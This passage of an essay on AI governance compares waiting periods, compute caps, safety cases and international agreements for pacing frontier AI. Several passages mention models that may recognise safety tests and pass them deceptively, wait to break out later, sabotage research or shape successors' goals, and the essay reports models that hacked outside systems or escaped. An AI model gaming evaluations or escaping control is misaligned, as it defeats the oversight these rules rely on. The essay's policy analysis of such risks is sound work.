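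The trial is less impressive as a sign of commitment. Westover, of the AI Futures Project, argues that a company shows it is serious by making a real sacrifice now, since promises to stop later are hard to believe. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, which suggests investors didn't expect the company to sacrifice much.

Longer waits would have a larger effect. Westover would accept six months, or a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests nine months. If a company produces a new model every three months, and each speeds up research by another 30%, a nine-month rule would leave its researchers three generations behind. They would work at 1/1.3³, or 46%, of the speed they could have reached. A nine-month rule would also postpone when models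 become capable enough to sabotage the research or shape their successors' goals.

To enforce a wait, an inspector needs to know when training ended and which models the researchers use. Both are easier to establish than a model's abilities, but a company could get round the rule in several ways. It could keep training one model and never declare it finished. It could train an older, permitted model on the new one's answers. It could also make many improvements that are each too small to trigger a wait. If the law covered only models at least 20% better than the last, four updates of 5% each would produce a model 22% better without a wait. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each update with the most recent model to have completed its wait.

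### Caps on computing power

A compute cap limits the chips a company may use to make AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose starting with disclosure. Each company would log who ran each job, on which chips and for how long. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs by purpose, and the company would convert time on different chips into a common unit and publish the totals. An independent auditor would check the totals.

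Larsen and Dean, who also work with the AI Futures Project, illustrate the change with an invented company.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The small remainder appears to be customers' use that the company later trains on, which counts towards capabilities. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (the runaway progress that recursive self-improvement might cause) by a year.

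A rough calculation supports a figure of that size. Going from 64% to 15% leaves less than a quarter of the chips. In Cotra's formula, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute, so losing that much experiment compute would slow progress to 48% of its former rate. But AI agents now do much of the labour, and they run on the same chips. If the cap reduced labour by the same proportion, progress would fall to 23%. If six months of work remained before the explosion when the cap began, the cap would add about six months at the 48% rate and about 20 months at the 23% rate, so a year is plausible.

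A 15% cap is therefore a half-speed rule or stricter, at least at first, but it loosens as companies buy more chips. If a company's total computing power grew by 180% a year, then after 17 months a 15% share would provide as much research compute as a 64% share does today. Westover's version avoids this by fixing the limit at 10% of the level at the end of 2026, or at zero.

In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues proposed minimum shares instead. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. They would also have to publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research. Auditors then wouldn't need to decide whether a project was really about safety, because no company would want to hand its rivals a valuable advance by labeling it safety research. But some researchers will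 make such an advance by accident, and nobody can take it back once it is published.

Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities towards the cap, even if it also improves safety, though they admit that they can't define such work precisely. Counting all such work protects the cap but may discourage the safety research that a slowdown is supposed to allow, since much of that research requires training and studying capable models.

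Small errors in the accounts would matter a lot. If the invented company secretly used the idle 7% of its chips for research, its reported 15% research share would actually be 22%, almost half as much again. A company could also rent chips that don't appear in its logs, or set up a separate firm that did AI research as an ordinary customer. Leicht thinks input limits are fairly easy to game. But nearly every other rule needs the same accounts. An inspector enforcing a waiting period, for example, has to know that the company isn't using the forbidden model on hidden chips.

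An economic model from outside the AI Futures Project raises a different doubt. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) compares taking extra compute for safety from capabilities research with taking it from customers. In the main case, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. Taking compute from customers, mostly early on, lowers it to 51% without delaying any new capability. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one further percentage point. When the probability at full speed is 25%, taking compute from customers lowers it to 14%.

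If Gan is right, Larsen and Dean's proposal sends most of the freed chips to the wrong place, since customers gain 32 percentage points and other R&D only seven. But Gan's model excludes very long delays because the regulator must keep every capability within a deadline. In Gan's other model, a slower policy lowered the risk from 75% to 8%, a far better result than any here. The two proposals could also be combined by capping capabilities research and sending most of the freed chips to safety. Companies would like that less because safety research, unlike serving customers, doesn't bring in revenue.

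### Proof of safety before each step

Caps and waits apply equally to careful and reckless companies, so many people would prefer a rule aimed at the danger itself. Under one popular version, a company has to present a safety case, an argument that its model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company must stop until it has dealt with their objections.

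Lifland, Halstead and colleagues thought a similar system would be ideal if there were enough time to prepare. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% existential risk per month. A company could then go faster by becoming safer. Several companies might agree to use algorithms that were safer but ten times less efficient. Under a compute cap, they would have no reason to do this. They could also move quickly through clearly safe stages and have more time with capable models afterwards.

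However, a monthly limit allows a company more total risk the longer it takes. At 1% a month, the total reaches 11% after one year and 21% after two. Limiting the total risk, or the risk of each new model, would avoid this.

Westover's main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of doing great harm is safe. The evidence would have to be strong. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerously misaligned, and the regulator will accept 1%. A safe model must then be about 25 times as likely to pass the tests as a dangerous one. If a dangerous model can recognise the tests and pass them half the time, while a safe one always passes, a pass lowers the risk only from 20% to about 11%. Repeating the tests doesn't help if the same model passes for the same reason each time.

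With such weak evidence, auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let companies continue. Westover expects dangerous models to receive official approval. Regulators could also favour one company over another, or hold everybody back for too long. Companies might even avoid tests that could reveal misbehaviour in their models, so the public would know less about frontier models.

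Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases, training runs and internal use, through a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power, although he thinks contested judgements are unavoidable for now. He would rather the government made them than the companies, which profit from going ahead.

Westover's objection applies mostly to using tests as permission. A model breaking out of its test environment is clear evidence of danger, but staying inside doesn't show that a model is safe, because it may be waiting to break out later. Regulators can therefore use a bad result as a reason to stop without treating a good one as a reason to speed up. Until the tests improve, the normal pace has to be based on something else.

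### Limits on progress itself

A speed limit in Leicht's sense would restrict how much more capable models become in a given period, however companies achieve the gains. This is the most direct way to turn a chosen pace into law. It would also rule out an intelligence explosion without anyone having to define recursive self-improvement. But the pace is hard to measure, and estimates of Anthropic's recent acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

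Lifland, Halstead and colleagues would measure capabilities and adjust the compute shares in response. They suggest using the Epoch index, with some private tests that companies can't train for. If models improved too fast, companies would have to devote less compute to research. Regulators would need to make large adjustments. By Cotra's formula, slowing algorithmic progress by a third through experiment compute alone would require cutting that compute by 56%.

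Regulators would also be adjusting late. If they needed three months of results to notice a change, and time horizons were growing tenfold a year, horizons would rise by almost 80% before anyone responded. A waiting period doesn't depend on those results, so it could prevent the worst surprises while regulators used the slower measurements to set the cap. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* would add a human check by requiring a responsible outside party to approve any decision to improve capabilities rapidly.

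### One group's forecasts

Nearly all the published delays come from the AI Futures Project or from people using its model. Lifland calls the uncertainty high, and his figures are the middle of wide ranges. The model's dates have also moved a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect AI research to be fully automated in 2027 unless people deliberately slow it. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected this soonest, had earlier given only even odds of it happening before 2029. The forecasters changed their minds largely because of METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

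ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much a single assumption can matter. His variant of the model separates two research skills. One is choosing small experiments whose results hold up at a larger scale, which companies can test and train for. The other is knowing whether a good test result means that a model is really more useful, which is hard to check. If AI improves at both skills equally fast, it can do nearly all white-collar work by June 2027. If it learns the second skill at a sixth of that speed, the date moves to February 2029.

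That difference of 20 months is longer than any delay these rules are supposed to gain. It also affects the delays themselves. A cap that slowed progress to 48% of its normal speed from January 2027 would add about five months on the earlier forecast and more than two years on the later one, because it would have longer to work. The modelled delays are therefore a poor guide to how much time a rule would gain, but a better guide to which rules would gain more. Postponing one training run while research continues will probably gain less than a short wait before using every new model, and that will gain less than taking away most of the research chips.

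The forecasts also affect how soon lawmakers need to act. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in August that the US government could already order companies to slow down and would need little time to set up the rules. A reader replied on the AI Futures Project blog that nobody has ever used the relevant laws to slow a technology. The Defense Production Act, for instance, exists to make factories produce more. The reader added that writing a regulation usually takes 12 to 24 months and that one judge could then suspend it. Governments can sometimes act much faster, as they did in June, when export controls took effect within days. But a cap imposed after AI had automated its own research would come too late to gain the modelled year.

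### Agreements meant to last for years

Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to spend it preparing something more durable. They name two candidates. *AI 2040: Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes an international effort to pace frontier AI development as part of a wider set of policies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, which they call Plan S, is stricter. Westover describes its aim as an international ban on AI until there is a science of building powerful AI safely.

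That science is the condition for lifting the ban. Lifland gives a similar condition for the AI Futures Project's general strategy, which is to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Westover thinks that under either plan, governments should judge what rate of progress would be good, using risk assessments as part of the evidence. Plan A would therefore leave more room for gradual changes than a ban, which has to end or be replaced.

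An inspector can't measure "a science" or "high confidence", and the "broad societal consensus" demanded for embryo editing had the same problem. Governments could make the condition more definite by naming a scientific body, setting a date for each of its reviews, and listing the results it would need to see. For instance, the list might require inspectors to find nearly all the flaws that another team had hidden in models more capable than those the inspectors practised on. The list could be wrong, but people could argue about it before anyone had billions of dollars depending on the answer.

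A pause by one company can have a simpler ending. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a version in which a company stops work on capabilities and resumes training if the others don't follow. Meanwhile its staff work on alignment and products, so the company can restart without rehiring them. This partly answers the worry that a halted industry would never recover. But managers still have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether rivals are really stopping, a problem Irving himself raises about promises to pause only if others do.

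### What any rule needs

The people who write any rule have to decide what to measure, what will trigger the restriction, who will audit the companies, and what would justify relaxing the restriction. For each rule, the entries below give one possible set of answers.

| Rule | Measure | Trigger | Auditor | Relax it when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | When training ended, and which models researchers use | A model clearly better than the last to complete its wait | Evaluators inside the company | Evaluators regularly finish their tests early |
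| Compute cap | Share of computing power spent on capabilities R&D | A date fixed in law | Auditors with access to all the logs | Safety research meets targets set in advance |
| Safety gate | Results of tests for dangerous behaviour | Training or first internal use of a new model | Testers the company doesn't choose | The company corrects the fault and passes new tests |
| Speed limit | Scores on tests that companies haven't seen | Scores rising faster than agreed | A government testing institute | Defences keep up with each new model |
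| International moratorium | Location and use of advanced chips | Agreement by the countries with most of the chips | Inspectors from several countries | A named scientific body finds that its listed conditions are met |

The trigger for a restriction should depend as little as possible on a company's opinion of its own model. A date or a chip count is crude, but the restriction can begin without anyone having to win an argument with the company first. Auditors need the power to look for things companies haven't declared, as well as to check their declarations. They also need to be able to report a breach without the company's permission, since Anthropic was able to redact key evidence from METR's assessment.

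People tend to neglect the condition for relaxing a rule. The 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA had no clear procedure for changes, and NIH took eighteen months to act on reassuring evidence. AI rules also need a procedure for tightening, because a later model may be more dangerous than the one the rule was written for.

Lawmakers also have to decide what happens if a review produces no agreement. A rule that expires unless they renew it is less likely to outlast its purpose, but opponents can end it just by delaying the vote. If a rule continues until repealed, its supporters can use the same delay to keep an outdated restriction in force. Congress has renewed its expiring restriction on embryo editing every year for about a decade, so an expiry date doesn't necessarily make a rule short-lived. Expiry is probably the better default for a waiting period on ordinary improvements, since a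 mistake would gain or lose only a few weeks. A limit on steps that might end human control should stay in force until somebody makes the case for lifting it.

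## Setting a pace when rivals may not slow down

A developer that slows down alone may let a more careless rival launch first. The best pace for everyone can therefore be too slow for any one developer to choose, and governments may race even when they agree about the danger.

### The chance of being overtaken

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. The leading developer can launch superintelligence today with a 20% probability of catastrophe, or spend a year on safety and launch with 15%. A rival's launch would carry a 30% risk. Whoever launches first settles the outcome, and *q* is the chance that the rival does so while the leader waits. The total risk of waiting is then

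(1 − *q*) × 15% + *q* × 30% = 15% + *q* × 15%

which is below 20% only if *q* is below one third.

| Chance of being overtaken | Total risk if the leader waits | Compared with launching now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 5 points lower |
| 20% | 18% | 2 points lower |
| 33% | 20% | the same |
| 50% | 22.5% | 2.5 points higher |
| 100% | 30% | 10 points higher |

If both developers could make a binding agreement to wait, the world would face a 15% risk. Without one, a leading developer that expects an even chance of being overtaken should launch at once, which raises the risk to 20%. The leader is trying to minimize the total risk in both cases, so the extra five percentage points come from the lack of an agreement, not from greed.

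People also die during a delay. At today's death rate, a one-year delay has to lower a 20% risk by about 0.6 percentage points to save lives on average, which lowers the limit on *q* from 33% to 29%.

The rival's caution matters as much as its speed. If the rival's launch carried the same 20% risk as the leader's launch today, waiting could not make things worse. If it carried 60%, the leader should wait only when the chance of being overtaken is below 11%. Developers may be too ready to believe that they are more careful than their rivals, which can't be true of all of them. Two equally careful companies that each put the other's risk at 30% could both launch early, each hoping to prevent a more dangerous launch by the other.

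A short wait can be worthwhile even when waiting a full year isn't. Suppose the rival has a one-in-three chance of launching during the year, spread evenly across the days, and the leader's risk falls steadily. The best wait is then about five and a half months, though it lowers the total risk only to 19.6%.

### Spending a lead

A developer with a reliable lead can pause for the length of that lead without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". Open models trail the frontier by four to seven months, according to the British estimate, which gives a rough idea of how long such a pause could last. If the leader's risk falls at the rate in the example, four months of safety work would cut it from 20% to 18.2%, and seven months would cut it to 16.9%. The leader would then have no lead left for a later emergency. Leads are also likely to stay short if every developer races to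 get one.

Carlsmith also considers a company that drops out of the race even though others will pass it. It might drop out because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, or because it hopes to reduce the pressure on others. It could still publish safety research that everyone can use, but the developers still in the race would be as dangerous as before.

### When both sides would rather wait

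Geoffrey Irving doubts that AI laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith's essay lends this some support by comparing AI development to a stag hunt. In that game, hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, and anyone who expects the others to leave should chase a hare instead.

In Carlsmith's example, a country's rushed launch carries a 50% risk of extinction and its rival's carries 60%, but the risk is 10% if neither rushes. The next table adds invented values for what each outcome is worth to the country: 1 for a future it leads, 0.5 for one its rival leads, 0.75 for a shared one and 0 for extinction. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first.

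| The country's choice | If the rival waits | If the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The country does best by doing whatever its rival does. It should wait if it thinks the rival is at least 46% likely to wait too. A government that keeps declaring that its opponent will never slow down may therefore cause the race it expects.

The result changes if both sides launch and either launch could kill everyone. If the two failures were independent and both sides rushed, the risk would be 80% and the outcome would be worth only 0.15. Waiting would then be better whatever the rival did.

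Carlsmith warns that real governments may have false beliefs or worse motives than the governments in this example. A government that puts the risk of its own launch at 5% would value rushing at 0.95, which is more than any shared future in the example, so it wouldn't want an agreement. Convincing evidence of danger might do more to change its mind than a rival's promise.

### The China argument

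The Trump administration refuses to pause because it expects China to carry on. Axios quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters." According to Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson said several Republicans fear regulation could let China win. Leavy (2026) also sides with the president in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

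Bessent's remark implies that a future led by China would be worth almost nothing. In the stag hunt example, a country that values its rival's leadership at less than one ninth of its own should rush even if the rival waits, assuming a shared future is still valued halfway between the two. Such a country would gain from an agreement but gain still more by secretly breaking it. Its rival may have the same incentive, so promises without inspections are almost worthless.

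Amodei accepts much of this argument. He wrote in his November essay that democracies "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies have to lead so that they can shape the rules. It attributes part of democracies' large advantage in computing power to export controls.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which abilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks how a slightly better model would bring military domination when factories, energy and alliances count too. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it. People who expect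 AI to make one country permanently dominant should take this doubt about control seriously, because losing control of a system that powerful would be extremely dangerous.

### Coordinating with democracies or with everyone

Amodei would start by coordinating the pace among democratic countries. To let their companies slow down safely, he wants stricter controls on exports of advanced chips to China and better protection against Chinese laboratories that misappropriate Western technology, Geo News reports. He also wants the United States to try to cooperate with China on safety while keeping the export controls.

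Those two aims may conflict if the controls make China less willing to cooperate. In the first example, suppose export controls halve the chance of being overtaken within a year, from 40% to 20%. The leader can then wait a year at a total risk of 18%, compared with 20% for launching now. Even if the controls made an agreement impossible, they would lower the risk more than talks would, unless the talks had at least a 40% chance of success.

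This calculation favours Amodei only if a year is enough. A 20% yearly chance of being overtaken becomes 67% over five years. Lifland thinks safety work needs many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so he considers an international agreement probably essential. He would pause AI research before negotiations begin, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed, he would try other ways to slow China down.

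Others object to a coalition that leaves out most of the world. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* proposes that the United Nations General Assembly begin work on verification before the next major leap in AI. Countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks would help set the standards, and a body with wider legitimacy could restrict the most dangerous systems. This would give a say to people who bear the risk but don't build the models. But the few countries with frontier developers could ignore the body, so it would still need American and Chinese support.

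The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* is more critical of export controls and argues that a struggle for dominance between the two countries would have many losers and no winners.

### Doubts about the companies' motives

David Sacks, who used to advise Trump on AI, says the companies' reasons for slowing down are not purely altruistic. He points out that a company whose product enabled a damaging cyberattack could owe enormous compensation. Geo News also reports that several technology investors accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants regulation to lock in its position at the top of the industry.

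Sacks may be right that liability worries the companies, but liability law is partly meant to make them careful. Amodei's proposed legislation would leave companies open to lawsuits for carelessness even if they followed its rules, which would be an odd thing to ask for if his main aim were legal protection. Liability isn't enough on its own, however, because nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

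The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss. If every company slows by the same proportion, the leader stays in front, and Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is now winning the race. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doubts that the industry should police itself. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis also say that rules set by the industry would not be enough.

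What companies tell legislators in private may be better evidence of their aims than their public statements. Alex Bores, a member of the New York state assembly, points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

### Pacing for the sake of speed

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) gives people who want rapid progress a slogan for slowing down: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

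The slogan could be literally true if accidents lead to long shutdowns. Suppose developers going at full speed have a serious accident after two and a half years of work, on average, and governments then close the industry for two years. Developers would be working only 56% of the time, so their average speed would be 56% of the maximum. If going at 80% of full speed made accidents eight times rarer, they would be working 91% of the time, and their average speed would be 73% of the maximum. These figures are invented, but they show how somebody could favour pacing without expecting AI to kill everyone.

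This argument is weaker if accidents have little effect on policy. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development, but no government shut down the industry. Even if one country did, developers elsewhere could continue.

### What companies have promised

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reports. The race calculation can justify both decisions, since a pause by one company may raise the total risk while a joint pause lowers it. But an advance commitment also lets outsiders hold a company to its word. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely,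 which leaves that judgement to the company.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain that "super intelligence" in the accord means AI in general, because Trump prefers that name. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies for four layers of control:

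1. Staff monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use.
2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outsider tests the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports.

None of these layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although it says laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei considered the accord only a start, while Sacks treated the job as done.

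The accord would still be useful if outside testers could publish their findings, since companies would then have some evidence of how careful their rivals are. But companies under commercial pressure may not honor a moral obligation. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

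### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of deals to limit output. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled.

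A concern for safety is not a reliable defence under antitrust law. An engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. Two AI companies that promised each other to delay their next models by six months would therefore be taking a legal risk, even if the delay made everyone safer. Amodei says some of the most helpful coordination needs government support for this reason.

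Congress could exempt such agreements from antitrust law. A regulator could also impose the same limit on every company, so that each obeys a rule instead of making a deal with its competitors. Companies could ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge their plan, but a favourable answer would not stop customers from suing.

Even without an exemption, the law lets any company slow down on its own, and it usually lets competitors share safety research and incident reports. Agreeing on common tests is less risky than agreeing on a release date, as long as the tests are not a disguised way of holding back products.

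### Talks between governments

At their summit in September 2026, Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The dialogue would cover risks and benefits, and the two governments would also set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

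The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The mood was warm, but their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*), and Voice of America found no mention of the agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

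Neither summit limited the speed of AI development, but the incident channel could affect a later decision about pace. If a Chinese model escaped as OpenAI's did, and Beijing told Washington, both governments would have better evidence of the danger and of each other's honesty. They would also be less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

Smaller groups of governments have made somewhat stronger commitments, at least in writing. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google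 and Meta did not sign, so the call does little to reassure a developer who fears being overtaken.

### What inspectors could check

An agreement between rivals is much more useful if each can see whether the other is keeping it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, inspects nuclear sites and tracks nuclear material. The biological weapons treaty that the Soviet Union broke had no comparable inspections.

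AI resembles both in some ways. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide, but a small team can look for better algorithms without needing a conspicuous building. The table gives rough judgements based mainly on Carlsmith's discussion.

| What states agree to limit | What inspectors could check | How a state might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of advanced chips | Output and sales of the few manufacturers | Smuggling, or hiding chips it already has |
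| Large data centres | Buildings, power use and the location of chips | Spreading chips over many small sites |
| Use of the chips | Meters on the chips, records and visits | Tampering with meters or mislabelling work |
| Research on algorithms | Very little without intrusive surveillance | Employing a small secret team |

Imperfect inspections can still make waiting worthwhile. In the first example, suppose the rival is certain to cheat and will launch first unless inspectors catch it in time for others to stop it. Waiting lowers the total risk if inspections succeed in this more than two thirds of the time. If the rival has only an even chance of cheating, they need to succeed more than one third of the time.

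Limits on computing power would have to become stricter as algorithms improved. Carlsmith also fears that even if two governments trusted each other's chip counts, they would still race secretly on algorithms, because neither could prove it had stopped.

A government could also expel the inspectors and openly resume work. Carlsmith thinks deterring this may require the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres, and countries could deliberately build approved data centres in places where others could destroy them. That would make cheating less attractive, but a mistaken accusation could start a war between nuclear powers.

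### Ideal restraint and real restraint

Carlsmith first imagines a world in which everyone complies and people can start and stop restraint sensibly, without bad side effects. He expects people in that world would delay superintelligence for several years while researchers worked on safety. The real world lacks those conditions, and he is much less sure which actual policies would do more good than harm.

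He is fairly hopeful about regulation within one country. America's aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes without building any, and an AI regulator could similarly approve models while companies competed to make them. If the regulator also kept companies' secrets, a company could show it how a model worked without helping rivals.

That arrangement is much harder to copy between countries. Suppose an American company has to convince an international body that its next model is safe, and the evidence reveals valuable training methods. If the body's Chinese staff pass those methods home, that could speed up a secret project there, and the agreement would gain less time than intended. The United States might then refuse to submit its evidence, or insist on a total halt that nobody knows how to end. Carlsmith suggests that AI tools might be able to check the evidence without revealing it, but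 he does not claim anyone has solved the problem.

Governments could avoid the dispute by combining their work in a single project, or one country could use its military power to impose limits on everyone else. Either would put enormous power in a few hands, which is one of Carlsmith's main worries about restraint. The surveillance needed to find all secret research on algorithms could also help a government crush its opponents. And if democracies slow down more than dictatorships do, restraint could help a dictatorship become permanently dominant.

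These dangers need weighing against the risk of catastrophe. Suppose an international agreement cuts the probability of extinction from 20% to 15%. Someone who thinks permanent dictatorship would be half as bad as extinction should support the agreement unless it raises the chance of dictatorship by more than ten percentage points. The limit falls to five percentage points for someone who thinks the two are equally bad.

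Racing can concentrate power too, since the winner might be one company or one government. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring openness and giving their powers an expiry date. An expiry date would protect people from a permanent world authority, but it could also restart the race on a date every government knew in advance.
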